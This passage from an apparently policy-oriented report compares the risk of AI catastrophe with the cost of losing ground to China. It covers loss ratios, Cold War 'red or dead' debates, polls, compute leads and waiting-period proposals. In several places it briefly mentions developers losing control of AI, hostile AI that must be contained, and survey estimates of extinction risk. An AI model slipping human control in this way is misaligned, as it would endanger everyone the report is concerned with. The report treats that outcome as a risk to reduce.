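In reality the chances would not be independent. One cyberattack might disable many weapons at once, and one unnoticed fault might ruin the whole operation. Nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate its chance of success. The defender can also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or use nuclear torpedoes and smuggled bombs to avoid missile defences.

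Aschenbrenner allows for inventions nobody has thought of yet, such as a way to deactivate every nuclear weapon remotely. Fearon admits he has no answer to some imaginable powers, including AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he thinks policy becomes impossible to discuss if AI may do anything physics permits. He also argues that racing to acquire such powers wouldn't make sense, because people couldn't trust even their own government with them.

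Fearon has the better argument for the first years after advanced AI arrives, when armies will still depend mostly on weapons that already exist. His argument is weaker if one country stays far ahead through a decade of explosive growth, because its rival may fall behind in hiding and protecting its weapons.

Nuclear deterrence also doesn't protect everyone. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or less important territory from a country that has them. In his example, China uses better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

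Even if AI never brings a decisive advantage, the belief that it will could lead governments to act more aggressively. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants considered how the US government should respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response. Frelinger and Mueller argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) that the United States should instead make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals develop.

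### Lost markets, a weaker military position and subjugation

People who warn about losing to China may mean a smaller share of the world's AI market, a worse military balance, or Chinese rule over everyone else. The evidence for these outcomes differs greatly.

A country can lose market share even if almost none of the steps from a technical lead to dominance occur. Chinese companies could win customers with cheap models that are slightly worse than American ones, as they do in Anthropic's bad scenario. Americans would lose income and influence but could still compete, and nuclear deterrence is irrelevant to such a loss.

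The military balance would shift against the United States if China gained a particular capability that the United States couldn't counter, such as cyberattacks that American defenders can't detect. The United States might then lose a war over Taiwan or have to live with hostile hackers in its power grid. This could happen even if Fearon is right, and even if American models remained the best, because China might be quicker to put good models to military use.

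Subjugation would mean that a foreign government could dictate how Americans live. It requires every step of the chain, including a way to overcome the American nuclear arsenal, and a government that wants to use its power that way. Aschenbrenner, who fears this outcome most, writes that he doesn't know the Chinese leadership's intentions. People in this debate often treat evidence of a milder loss, such as a strong Chinese model or a new drone, as evidence that subjugation is near.

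In the formula, R should be an average over these outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is after a safe Chinese victory. Suppose the value of 0.3 in the earlier example was based on subjugation being certain. If the chance of subjugation is only one in four, and the milder losses are negligible, R falls to 0.075. The testing measure in that example would then be worthwhile as long as it lowered the country's win probability by less than 12 points, instead of 4.9.

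## How bad foreign dominance would be for citizens, compared with catastrophe

The worked example used an illustrative loss ratio of 0.3. To choose a better number, a government has to estimate what its citizens would lose under a dominant rival and how long each loss would last.

### What citizens could lose

| Loss | How long it could last | Whether standard cost-benefit methods can price it |
|---|---|---|
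| Lives, if the rival starts a war that it would otherwise have avoided | The deaths are permanent, but the war ends | Yes, with the value of a statistical life |
| Income, from lost markets or trade terms that the rival dictates | Until the country catches up or finds other customers | Yes, as lost output |
| Self-government | Until the rival's power fades, which might never happen | No |
| Civil liberty | As long as the rival, or local rulers it supports, can enforce its wishes | No |

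The two losses that agencies can price are small compared with a catastrophe. The catastrophe that Shulman and Thornley consider would kill about 180 million Americans. A war over Taiwan that killed 10,000 would cost $142 billion at $14.2 million a life but add only about 0.00006 to the loss ratio. Even a million deaths would add less than 0.006.

If foreign dominance also cost Americans a tenth of their national income for 40 years, the loss would be about $120 trillion before discounting, since the US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year. The deaths in the catastrophe, priced in the same way, come to about $2,600 trillion, so the lost income adds less than 0.05 to the ratio. The value of a statistical life may overstate the harm from those deaths, but it would have to be more than six times too high for lost income alone to justify a ratio of 0.3.

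Anyone who uses a ratio that high is mostly counting lost freedom. The American philosopher Sidney Hook (1962) described what was at stake in the Cold War as people's freedom to choose their own way of life, to say no to tyranny and to be different. Agencies can't infer a price for these freedoms from what people pay for safety products such as bicycle helmets, as they can for a lower risk of death.

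A rough alternative is to estimate how much worse each year of life would be under foreign rule. Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone, citizens have 40 years left on average, and a year under foreign rule is worth 30 percent less to them than a free one. The ratio is then 0.3 if foreign rule lasts all 40 years and 0.075 if it lasts ten. The ratio is higher if the catastrophe leaves many survivors, because D is then smaller.

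Counting citizens who are not yet born makes how long foreign dominance lasts matter even more. They would lose everything from extinction, but most would lose very little from a foreign regime that collapsed after 50 years, so the ratio would fall towards zero. If the regime never collapsed, the ratio would stay at 0.3.

### Russell and Hook on domination and extinction

Cold War writers argued about whether it was better to live under Communist rule or die in a nuclear war ("red or dead"). Hook and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell debated this in *The New Leader* in 1958. Russell recalls in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* that Hook found the idea of Russia ruling the world so dreadful that he thought it would be better for the human race to cease to exist. That view amounts to a loss ratio above 1.

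Russell put the ratio below 1, because nobody knows the future and life may get much better if people survive. He pointed out that Genghis Khan's horrible rule was followed only a generation later by Kublai Khan's admirable one. He admitted that Hook could have found plenty of examples on the other side, and that his own appeal to hope was not a logical argument.

Russell (1961) argued in *Has Man a Future?* that people had reformed or swept away many dreadful tyrannies, but nobody could build anything on "a world of corpses". He wasn't recommending surrender. The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter* notes that his book *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* nowhere advocates it.

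In his 1962 essay, Hook called it absurd to think that nuclear war and surrender were the only options, since the balance of terror was holding. He also thought it dogmatic to predict that a nuclear war would kill everyone. His most relevant argument today is that a worldwide tyranny might not end. People who resisted Hitler could draw hope from the countries that were still free. A Communist dictatorship, Hook wrote, would set up its own underground movement to destroy the real one. If the dictatorship alone had nuclear weapons, it could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered resistance fighters.

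Events have so far supported Russell's view. Soviet control of Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989, mostly peacefully, and the Soviet Union dissolved two years later. But the Soviet Union never had the monopoly that Hook described, and it relied on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders. A state with advanced AI might have neither weakness. If AI systems could read everyone's messages and robot police always obeyed orders, as Aschenbrenner fears, a population might have no way to remove its rulers, which is the best argument for a high ratio.

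Even permanent repression gives a ratio above 1 only if life under it is worse than death. The philosopher Jefferson McMahan, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), thought that most Americans would find life under Soviet domination worth living, as most people already living under it did. He added that anyone who preferred death could still choose it under Soviet rule, whereas a nuclear war would kill people who wanted to live. But a state with total surveillance might not leave people that choice.

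Hook asked why anyone should have died fighting Hitler if survival on any terms was what mattered. McMahan answers arguments of this kind by saying that people who risk their own lives for their country generally expect others to survive, so their courage doesn't show that they would risk everybody's life.

### Whether a dominant state would rule distant citizens

A dominant China could take a great deal from Americans without governing them. It might dictate terms of trade, force the United States to abandon its allies in Asia, or demand that American companies silence critics of China. These would be serious losses, but most people's daily lives would change much less than under direct rule.

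McMahan thought the Soviet Union would face "predictably insurmountable problems" in controlling a country as large as the United States, whose people were united in their hostility to Soviet communism. AI could make such control much easier by replacing the occupying soldiers and informers, but it would not give China a reason to seek it. Amodei, who fears a Chinese lead, has written that the most likely victims of the Chinese Communist Party's AI-enabled repression are the Chinese people themselves. A government can repress its own people while having little interest in running distant countries.

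The ratio therefore depends on which country is calculating it. Taiwan, which the Chinese government claims as its territory, has far more reason than the United States to expect direct Chinese rule, so the Taiwanese government should use a higher ratio.

Dominance by a foreign state with advanced AI could be worse for citizens than past conquests were. Conquerors used to need their subjects to work and pay taxes, so they had some reason to keep them alive and productive. A state whose AI systems did all the work would need nothing from Americans. It might leave them alone, but it would lose little by treating them terribly.

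These assumptions can produce very different ratios. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of subjugation after a safe Chinese victory, expects it to last a lifetime and thinks it would halve the value of life gets 0.25. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent, expects subjugation to last 20 of the remaining 40 years and thinks it would take away 30 percent of life's value gets 0.015, before adding lost income. For the United States, a ratio between a few hundredths and 0.3 seems easier to defend than one near 1, which requires subjugation to be nearly certain, permanent and about as bad as death.

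### When a country's own government abuses the power

A safe win by the country's own developers could also harm its citizens, which the analysis so far has left out. If advanced AI gives a government decisive power over other states, it probably also gives that government, or whoever controls the AI, enormous power over the country's own citizens. An army of robots that would never join a rebellion would be as useful to an American president who refused to leave office as to a foreign dictator.

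Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that rulers at home would abuse AI as badly as a foreign power would. A safe win then has an expected loss of 0.03, and the ratio falls only from 0.3 to about 0.28. If the chance is 50 percent, the ratio falls to about 0.18. The possibility of abuse at home therefore lowers the ratio a lot only for people who think such abuse is quite likely.

Citizens can vote out or prosecute their own rulers, so in one respect those rulers would have a stronger motive to control and abuse them than a government on another continent would. But domestic rulers also start out under laws and courts that a foreign power could ignore.

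Rivalry can weaken those protections. Russell complained in 1961 that the more tense the Cold War became, the more people would think crimes against liberty were justified in the name of liberty. One of his examples was the folk singer Pete Seeger, whom a court had just sentenced to a year in prison for contempt of Congress after he refused to answer a committee's questions about Communism. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1962, so the protections worked in his case. They might fail if a government built advanced AI in secret under emergency powers, and racing could make that more likely. The formula omits this harm from racing because it treats the quality of a safe win as fixed.

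### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

In 1980, the philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed the disaster avoidance principle for choosing between disasters when nobody can put reliable numbers on them. It says to pick the option with the lowest chance of any disaster, even if that option has a higher chance of the worst one. He used it to defend nuclear deterrence. Deterrence carried some risk of nuclear war, but he thought the United States would be more likely to fall under Soviet domination if it disarmed than to suffer a nuclear war if it didn't.

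McMahan quotes the rule's two conditions. The person choosing must have no reliable numerical estimates of how bad or how probable the disasters are, but must be confident about which is worse and which is more likely.

The rule counts every disaster equally, so in an AI race it gives the same answers as the formula with a loss ratio of 1. It is therefore much less favourable to safety measures than the formula with a ratio of 0.3. The table applies the rule to the testing measure from the worked example, using the version that lowers the win probability by two points.

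| | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of foreign dominance | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 11.0% | 17.0% | 28.0% |
| Testing measure | 9.5% | 18.7% | 28.2% |

The measure narrowly fails Kavka's rule. McMahan defends a different rule, which allows the chance of the lesser disaster to rise somewhat more than the chance of the far worse one falls. Here the chance of catastrophe falls by about 1.5 percentage points and the chance of dominance rises by 1.7, so the measure passes his rule. The formula favours it at any loss ratio below 0.86.

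Kavka's first condition holds fairly well for AI, given how widely the estimates in Karnofsky's survey differed. The second is harder to meet because it requires knowing which option has the lower total chance of disaster, and McMahan points out that ranking the separate chances may not settle this. In the table, catastrophe without the measure is less likely than dominance with it, which favours racing. But dominance without the measure is more likely than catastrophe with it, which favours the measure. Finding the smaller total requires adding up the numbers, but the rule is meant for cases without reliable numbers.

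Kavka's nuclear case was easier because even McMahan agreed that deterrence made Soviet domination unlikely. Racing to develop AI offers no such protection when the rival is only months behind. Most safety measures also change the odds only slightly, far less than giving up nuclear weapons would have, so they are harder to rank without numbers.

Kavka conceded that if the worse disaster is already likely, avoiding all disaster is "a rather forlorn hope" and people should concentrate on making the disaster smaller. Someone who thinks an AI race has a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe therefore can't use his principle to defend racing. The principle suits people who think catastrophe is unlikely but can't say how unlikely, and who are sure that caution would greatly raise the chance of foreign rule.

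### What polls say about safety, speed and China

A government could also ask its citizens. During a Cold War crisis over Berlin, Britain's Gallup poll asked whether people would rather be "Red than dead". *Time* magazine reported that 31 percent chose Red, 21 percent preferred nuclear war to Communist rule, and 48 percent refused to answer. About three in five of those who answered therefore put the loss ratio below 1. *Time* called the question loaded, and the number of refusals suggests that many people rejected the choice, as Hook did.

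The questions in recent American polls are milder. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that only 23 percent in the Axios Harris poll of May 2025 wanted companies to develop AI quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if that led to mistakes. That question didn't mention China. In a Fox News survey that did, reported by Balara (2025) in December, 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks to the United States, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

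The polling firm Change Research asked about the trade-off more directly in a survey of 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026, described in Swartz (2026), *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. A majority preferred stricter rules even if this might cede the American lead in AI to China, and more Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. In a survey of 2,299 voters in March 2025, a majority wanted stricter rules even if the rules made American companies less competitive. Most also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down.

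The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a 10–11 June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

When pollsters ask only about leadership in AI, most people say it matters. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37 percent of 2,000 Americans surveyed in spring 2025 rated its importance 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 38 percent gave a 10 for how concerned they would be if China led. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey conducted on 22–28 June 2026, about four in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not at all important. In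 a Gallup survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, yet Americans still preferred to keep rules for safety and security even if development slowed.

These answers show that a politician who slows AI development for safety needn't expect most voters to object. They are much weaker evidence about R. A voter might choose stricter rules because Chinese dominance seems bearable, because the country seems unlikely to lose its lead under them, or because AI seems dangerous for other reasons, such as lost jobs. Voters could also take "falling behind China" to mean anything from lower sales to foreign rule.

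The polls described here also don't specify how much safer the rules would make AI or how much they would reduce the chance of winning. Using the worked example's figures, a voter who supported the testing measure despite a drop of two percentage points in the chance of winning would reveal only that their loss ratio was below 0.86. Support despite a ten-point drop would put the ratio below about 0.11.

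A more useful survey would describe life under a dominant China in some detail, then ask how many percentage points of added risk of that life people would accept to cut the risk of a catastrophe by one point. Someone who would accept at most ten points has a loss ratio of 0.1. Many people find small probabilities hard to compare, so the survey would need to present the same odds in different ways and check whether their answers changed.

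## How much of a national lead safety measures cost

At a loss ratio of 0.3, the testing measure in the worked example is worth taking unless it lowers the country's win probability by more than 4.9 points. Whether a real measure would lower it that much depends on the size of the country's lead and on the measure's safety tax, meaning the speed or capability that developers give up by taking it. Publishing a safety policy takes some employees' time. A rule that keeps developers from using a new model in their research for three months could set them back far more, while better protection against theft may increase the country's lead.

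### How far ahead the United States is

America appears to be only months ahead of China but to have far more computing power. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, with roughly seven times as much computing power. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long downloadable models take to match the scores of earlier closed ones. On 3 December the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

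The measured American lead depends heavily on the test. The Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng, in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?", 2026), cites an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks twelfth with 47. Kimi ranked fourth before the index was revised in late October. The new version has more software engineering and scientific research, and more unpublished questions. Qi thinks it may have exposed a gap that older tests missed. If so, the lead is largest in the skills that matter most for building better AI.

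Estimates of the advantage in computing power are closer together. Scott Alexander put it at ten to one in November 2025, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, puts it at nine to one. Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, which is longer than the gap between the two countries' models. One reason for the difference, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that even American companies spend only a fraction of their computing power on training frontier models, so a country with much less can still train a competitive one. But that country has fewer chips left for running AI across its economy and testing research ideas.

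### Rules that cost money but little time

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates the safety tax from the laws under debate in late 2025, mainly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws ask the biggest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so.

Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, run similar tests on budgets that Alexander estimates at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company that runs them itself. He guesses that training GPT-6 will cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add about a thousandth to that cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. He adds perhaps another 1 percent for what campaigners may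 ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With that 2 percent spent on safety, American developers who could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best could train one about 9.8 times bigger.

Alexander assumes that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. If equal percentage increases in computing power are worth equal amounts of time, a 2 percent cost sets American developers back three to six days.

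He also considers the case where his estimate is off by a factor of ten and ten such rules accumulate. Ten rules that each added 10 percent would multiply training costs by 2.6. By the same conversion, that would shorten the American lead in models by five to ten months, which is roughly all of it. His conclusion is convincing for the laws he examined, but it doesn't extend to every law that might follow.

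Some effects of safety measures are hard to express as a share of training spending. A company can buy more chips to make up for higher costs, but it can't recover a month in which the law forbids it to use its own model. Skilled people are also scarce. One commenter on the blog Strange Loop Canon thinks most AI researchers would not want to do much compliance work. Another replies that such work on frontier models is mostly similar to applied research.

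Alexander worries more about rules on how people use AI, such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess every year whether the AI discriminates. He thinks China accepts that its models will lag and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, drones and public services faster. If he is right, a rule that discourages thousands of small organisations from adopting AI would hurt the United States in adoption, where it is weakest. The safety laws he examined apply to almost none of those organisations.

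### Security and chip controls

A safety measure can also lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Alexander points out that a data centre secure enough to contain a hostile AI will also keep out Chinese spies. Chips that report their location would help inspectors monitor an international agreement and be harder to smuggle.

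Chip export controls and anti-smuggling enforcement could affect the US lead far more than safety testing. Alexander cites projections for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in which the United States adds 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggles chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate. If Washington let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, the ratio would fall to about 2. By Alexander's conversion, a lasting fall from 10 to 2 would shorten the US lead by 8 to 17 months, while safety laws might shorten it by three to six days.

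Smuggling is still a large problem. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of such chips at $10 billion. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology, but it is unclear how strict the government will be. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects something in between.

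Strong security also slows AI development, because researchers get less done when they have to work on isolated machines and ask permission to see a model's weights. But Parrack calls a lead that a rival can steal "functionally illusory".

### Waiting periods and limits on research

Other measures reduce risk by slowing development itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build AI first, but wants developers to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". One of his proposals would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. He has committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day version.

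In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of such periods using two milestones. The first is an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which could fully automate AI research. The second is an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work, which is close to this report's definition of advanced AI.

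| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, so the real delays could easily be much shorter or longer. They also assume more than any company has promised. Lifland calls it generous to assume the longer period would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in an AI model. The 14-day figures assume the company keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid AI progress. If Anthropic were the only company to keep it, the national delay would be shorter.

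The delay grows from the first milestone to the second because AI does a growing share of the research. Each new model starts helping later than it would have, so its successor arrives later too.

Putting off a single training run has much less effect. In Lifland's model, delaying a pretraining run, the long first stage of training, by six weeks pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because researchers keep working in the meantime and can begin the run with better methods. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A delay that sounds substantial may therefore reduce a country's lead very little, but it also adds almost no time for safety work.

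A limit on research computing power would slow AI development much more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than 15 percent of their computing power to make AI more capable, compared with 64 percent at the company in its example. The rest would go to serving customers, safety research and other uses. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of explosive AI progress by a year, but say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

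### What a delay does to the chance of winning

To estimate how a delay changes its chance of winning, a government has to guess how uncertain the race is. Suppose American developers would on average reach advanced AI 7.5 months before Chinese ones, the middle of Wang's range, and have an 80 percent chance of arriving first, as in the worked example. If the gap follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about nine months. Each of the first few months of delay then lowers the American chance of winning by about three percentage points, so the testing measure's 4.9 points correspond to about six weeks of delay.

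The table applies this curve to the delays above, keeping the Chinese arrival date fixed. The last column shows how much each measure must reduce own risk, starting from 10 percent, to be worth taking at a loss ratio of 0.3.

| Measure | Delay | Win probability | Own risk at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 80% | 10% |
| Safety laws that add 2% to training costs | 3 to 6 days | Just under 80% | 9.8 to 9.9% |
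| 14-day waiting period | 4 weeks | 77% | 8.8% |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months | 67 to 61% | 4.2 to 0.5% |
| 15% cap on research computing power | About a year | 31% | Never |

The safety laws and the short waiting period seem to take little from the national lead. Testing is worth the three to six days of lead it takes if it prevents even one in forty of the catastrophes that American developers would otherwise cause. The longer waiting period is worth the lost lead only if it prevents more than half of them, and the cap would not be worth it even if it prevented all of them.

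The results for the longer delays are sensitive to the inputs. At a loss ratio of 0.1, a five-month delay breaks even if it cuts own risk to 5.8 percent, instead of 0.5 percent. The size of the lead also matters. If American developers would otherwise arrive 15 months early, with the same uncertainty, the first month of delay loses them about one point instead of three. The table also assumes that Chinese developers carry on exactly as before, the assumption the two sides of this debate disagree about most.

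### Whether the United States can afford to go slower

Parrack thinks the United States could probably adopt pacing, or deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than it could while continuing to deploy it, without losing too much of its lead. The argument relies much more on the American advantage in computing power than on the few months' lead in models.

A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that when the two laboratories' AI is equally capable, the extra computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. The American laboratory could match the Chinese one's research speed with about 29 percent of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and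 customers. If it used twice as much computing power for research as the Chinese laboratory, its lead would still grow.

By the same reasoning, Larsen and Dean's cap, which cuts research from 64 to 15 percent of a company's computing power, would leave less than a quarter of the original amount for research. If Chinese laboratories also use 64 percent for research and don't change, the American laboratory would go from 3.5 times as much research computing power to about 0.8 times. A cap of around 20 percent would keep the two about level.

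Parrack also suggests that pacing may lose no time overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier company might have avoided them. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one company, and other American developers kept working during its pauses. A slower pace also makes up for the time it loses only if it prevents accidents rather than delaying them.

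Parrack thinks the United States would benefit from being able to run about nine times as many AI workers as China, even without faster research. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much computing power as China left for everything else. American companies could then assign several AI defenders to each Chinese AI attacker. Having more defenders helps less if the Chinese systems are much more capable, since a hundred mediocre defenders may all miss the same flaw.

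Amodei takes a similar position. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, including three bills, two of which are AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Lifland agrees that some slowing is worthwhile but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead is far too short for that, so Lifland also wants an agreement with China. Hal Brands, in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), likewise makes Chinese restraint a condition.

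### The argument that slowing down hands China the lead

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, writes that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the open-weight model (one anyone can download and change) that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both routes.

The objection about open-weight models is a good one. Amodei wants someone to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. A rule requiring this could keep American companies out of the open-weight market, where China already leads. People downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. But losing that market is one of the milder forms of dominance loss, which supports a low loss ratio for this part of the harm.

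The objection about superintelligence is more serious. Whether it holds depends mainly on how much computing power China can gather and how much of China's progress comes from the United States.

The first of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep competing. Parrack's 3.5-to-1 figure compares the leading American laboratory with the biggest Chinese one. If the Chinese laboratory holds only 20 percent of China's computing power, a project with all of it would have about 1.4 times as much as the American laboratory. Pooling would put China ahead unless its biggest laboratory already holds more than 29 percent. The United States could respond by pooling too, and would then have nine times as much as China. That would require competing companies to share chips, and perhaps a change in antitrust law, so a government that plans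 to slow down should arrange it beforehand. Pooling would also leave China with fewer chips to serve its factories and customers.

Parrack also asks what happens if export controls fail while the United States is going slowly, which is the biggest danger to the argument. If the national advantage in computing power fell from 9:1 to 2:1, and the leading American laboratory's advantage fell in proportion, that laboratory would have about 0.8 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. It could then no longer match Chinese research speed, even if it used all its computing power for research.

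China would struggle to make up the difference by itself in the next two years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has lower yields and makes worse chips than Taiwan's TSMC, whose advantage relies on machines made only by the Dutch company ASML. The project expects the crucial period for AI progress to be 2027 and 2028, when China will probably still need smuggled chips to keep pace. The United States therefore has considerable control over whether this objection holds, and can make a slowdown conditional on enforcement.

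The third objection is that the United States could slow down too much and fall behind by accident. If an American laboratory fell two months behind and then returned to full speed, doing research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese rival, it would catch up in a little over two months. But Parrack's figure holds only while both laboratories' AI is equally capable. If the Chinese laboratory's AI were already making that laboratory's research four times faster, the gap would widen even with the American laboratory at full speed. Chinese developers might also keep their best model secret, in which case American officials would learn that they had lost the lead only when it was too late to catch up.

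### How much of China's progress comes from American models

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that the measured gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show what would happen if American developers slowed down. They separate capabilities that China produces with its own chips, researchers and data from those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it may contribute a lot and American companies can do something about it.

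A follower that depends on copying can catch up with the leader but can't easily pass it. If Chinese laboratories mostly learn from American models, slower American progress will slow them too. *America First*, an essay on coordinated pacing, calls this very plausible. If a waiting period of 60 to 90 days set Chinese developers back half as much as American ones, the American win probability would be 71 to 74 percent instead of 61 to 67, and the waiting period would break even at an own risk of 6.3 to 7.6 percent. If it set Chinese developers back as much as American ones, it would not lower the American win probability.

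Chinese laboratories also make advances of their own. In April 2026, Chan told a US House committee about a DeepSeek method that reduces the cost of processing long texts. Other Chinese laboratories have adopted it, and Moonshot AI has developed another. Such work would continue through an American slowdown. It is hard to estimate how much it contributes to Chinese progress, and a company that copies well may also be good at original research once there is less to copy.

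*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models. If a Chinese laboratory took the lead and kept publishing its weights, American companies could study and use them within days. That access would limit how far they fell behind, but they would lose it as soon as China decided that its best model was too valuable to share.

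People who want to slow down and people who want to race both have reason to stop Chinese companies from distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. But stopping it would change the argument over how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, partly because American companies are cracking down on distillation. A longer lead would give the United States more time for safety measures. However, China would then have to rely on its own methods, which an American slowdown doesn't affect, so each further month of delay would shorten the lead by nearly a full month.

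Theft of model weights is more dangerous during a mandatory waiting period than at other times. The law would bar American developers from using a powerful new model in research, while a Chinese laboratory that stole it could use it the same day. Without strong security, a 90-day rule could therefore give the thief a 90-day head start, so that security has to be in place before such a rule takes effect.

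## How much of the catastrophe risk comes from a country's own developers

An American safety rule binds American developers, and even the strictest one doesn't directly stop a Chinese laboratory from losing control of its AI. The share of the risk that comes from developers at home therefore limits how much domestic safety work can achieve.

### Calculating the share

Each country's contribution to the catastrophe risk is its chance of arriving first multiplied by the risk if it does. In the worked example, American developers contribute 8 percentage points (80 percent of 10) and Chinese developers contribute 3 (20 percent of 15). American developers therefore account for 8 of the 11 points, or 73 percent.

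| Win probability | Own risk | Rival risk | Points from own developers | Points from the rival's | Own share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 15% | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 80% | 1% | 1.5% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| 80% | 10% | 40% | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 60% | 10% | 15% | 6 | 6 | 50% |

The first two rows have the same share because the ratio between the two risks is the same in both. With an 80 percent chance of arriving first, American developers create most of the risk unless Chinese developers are more than four times as likely to lose control. A Chinese official using the same figures would find that China's own developers create 27 percent of the risk. For a country with no frontier developers, the share would be zero.

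The rival matters more if both countries eventually build advanced AI. In that case, the example's chance of catastrophe rises to 23.5 percent. Eliminating American risk would lower that chance by 8.5 points, about as much as before, while eliminating Chinese risk would lower it by 13.5 points instead of 3.

### How likely a catastrophe is

People in the AI industry call their guess at the chance of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that nobody has a scientific way to calculate it, and that some people use the term to mean human extinction while others mean something broader.

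The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median of 1,321 answers was 5 percent, and the mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because some respondents gave very high numbers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey used four versions of the question, and the median was 10 percent on one of them.

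Estimates vary widely depending on who is asked. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 percent, but people who attend such events are unusually worried. Forecasters in a tournament on existential risks put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent.

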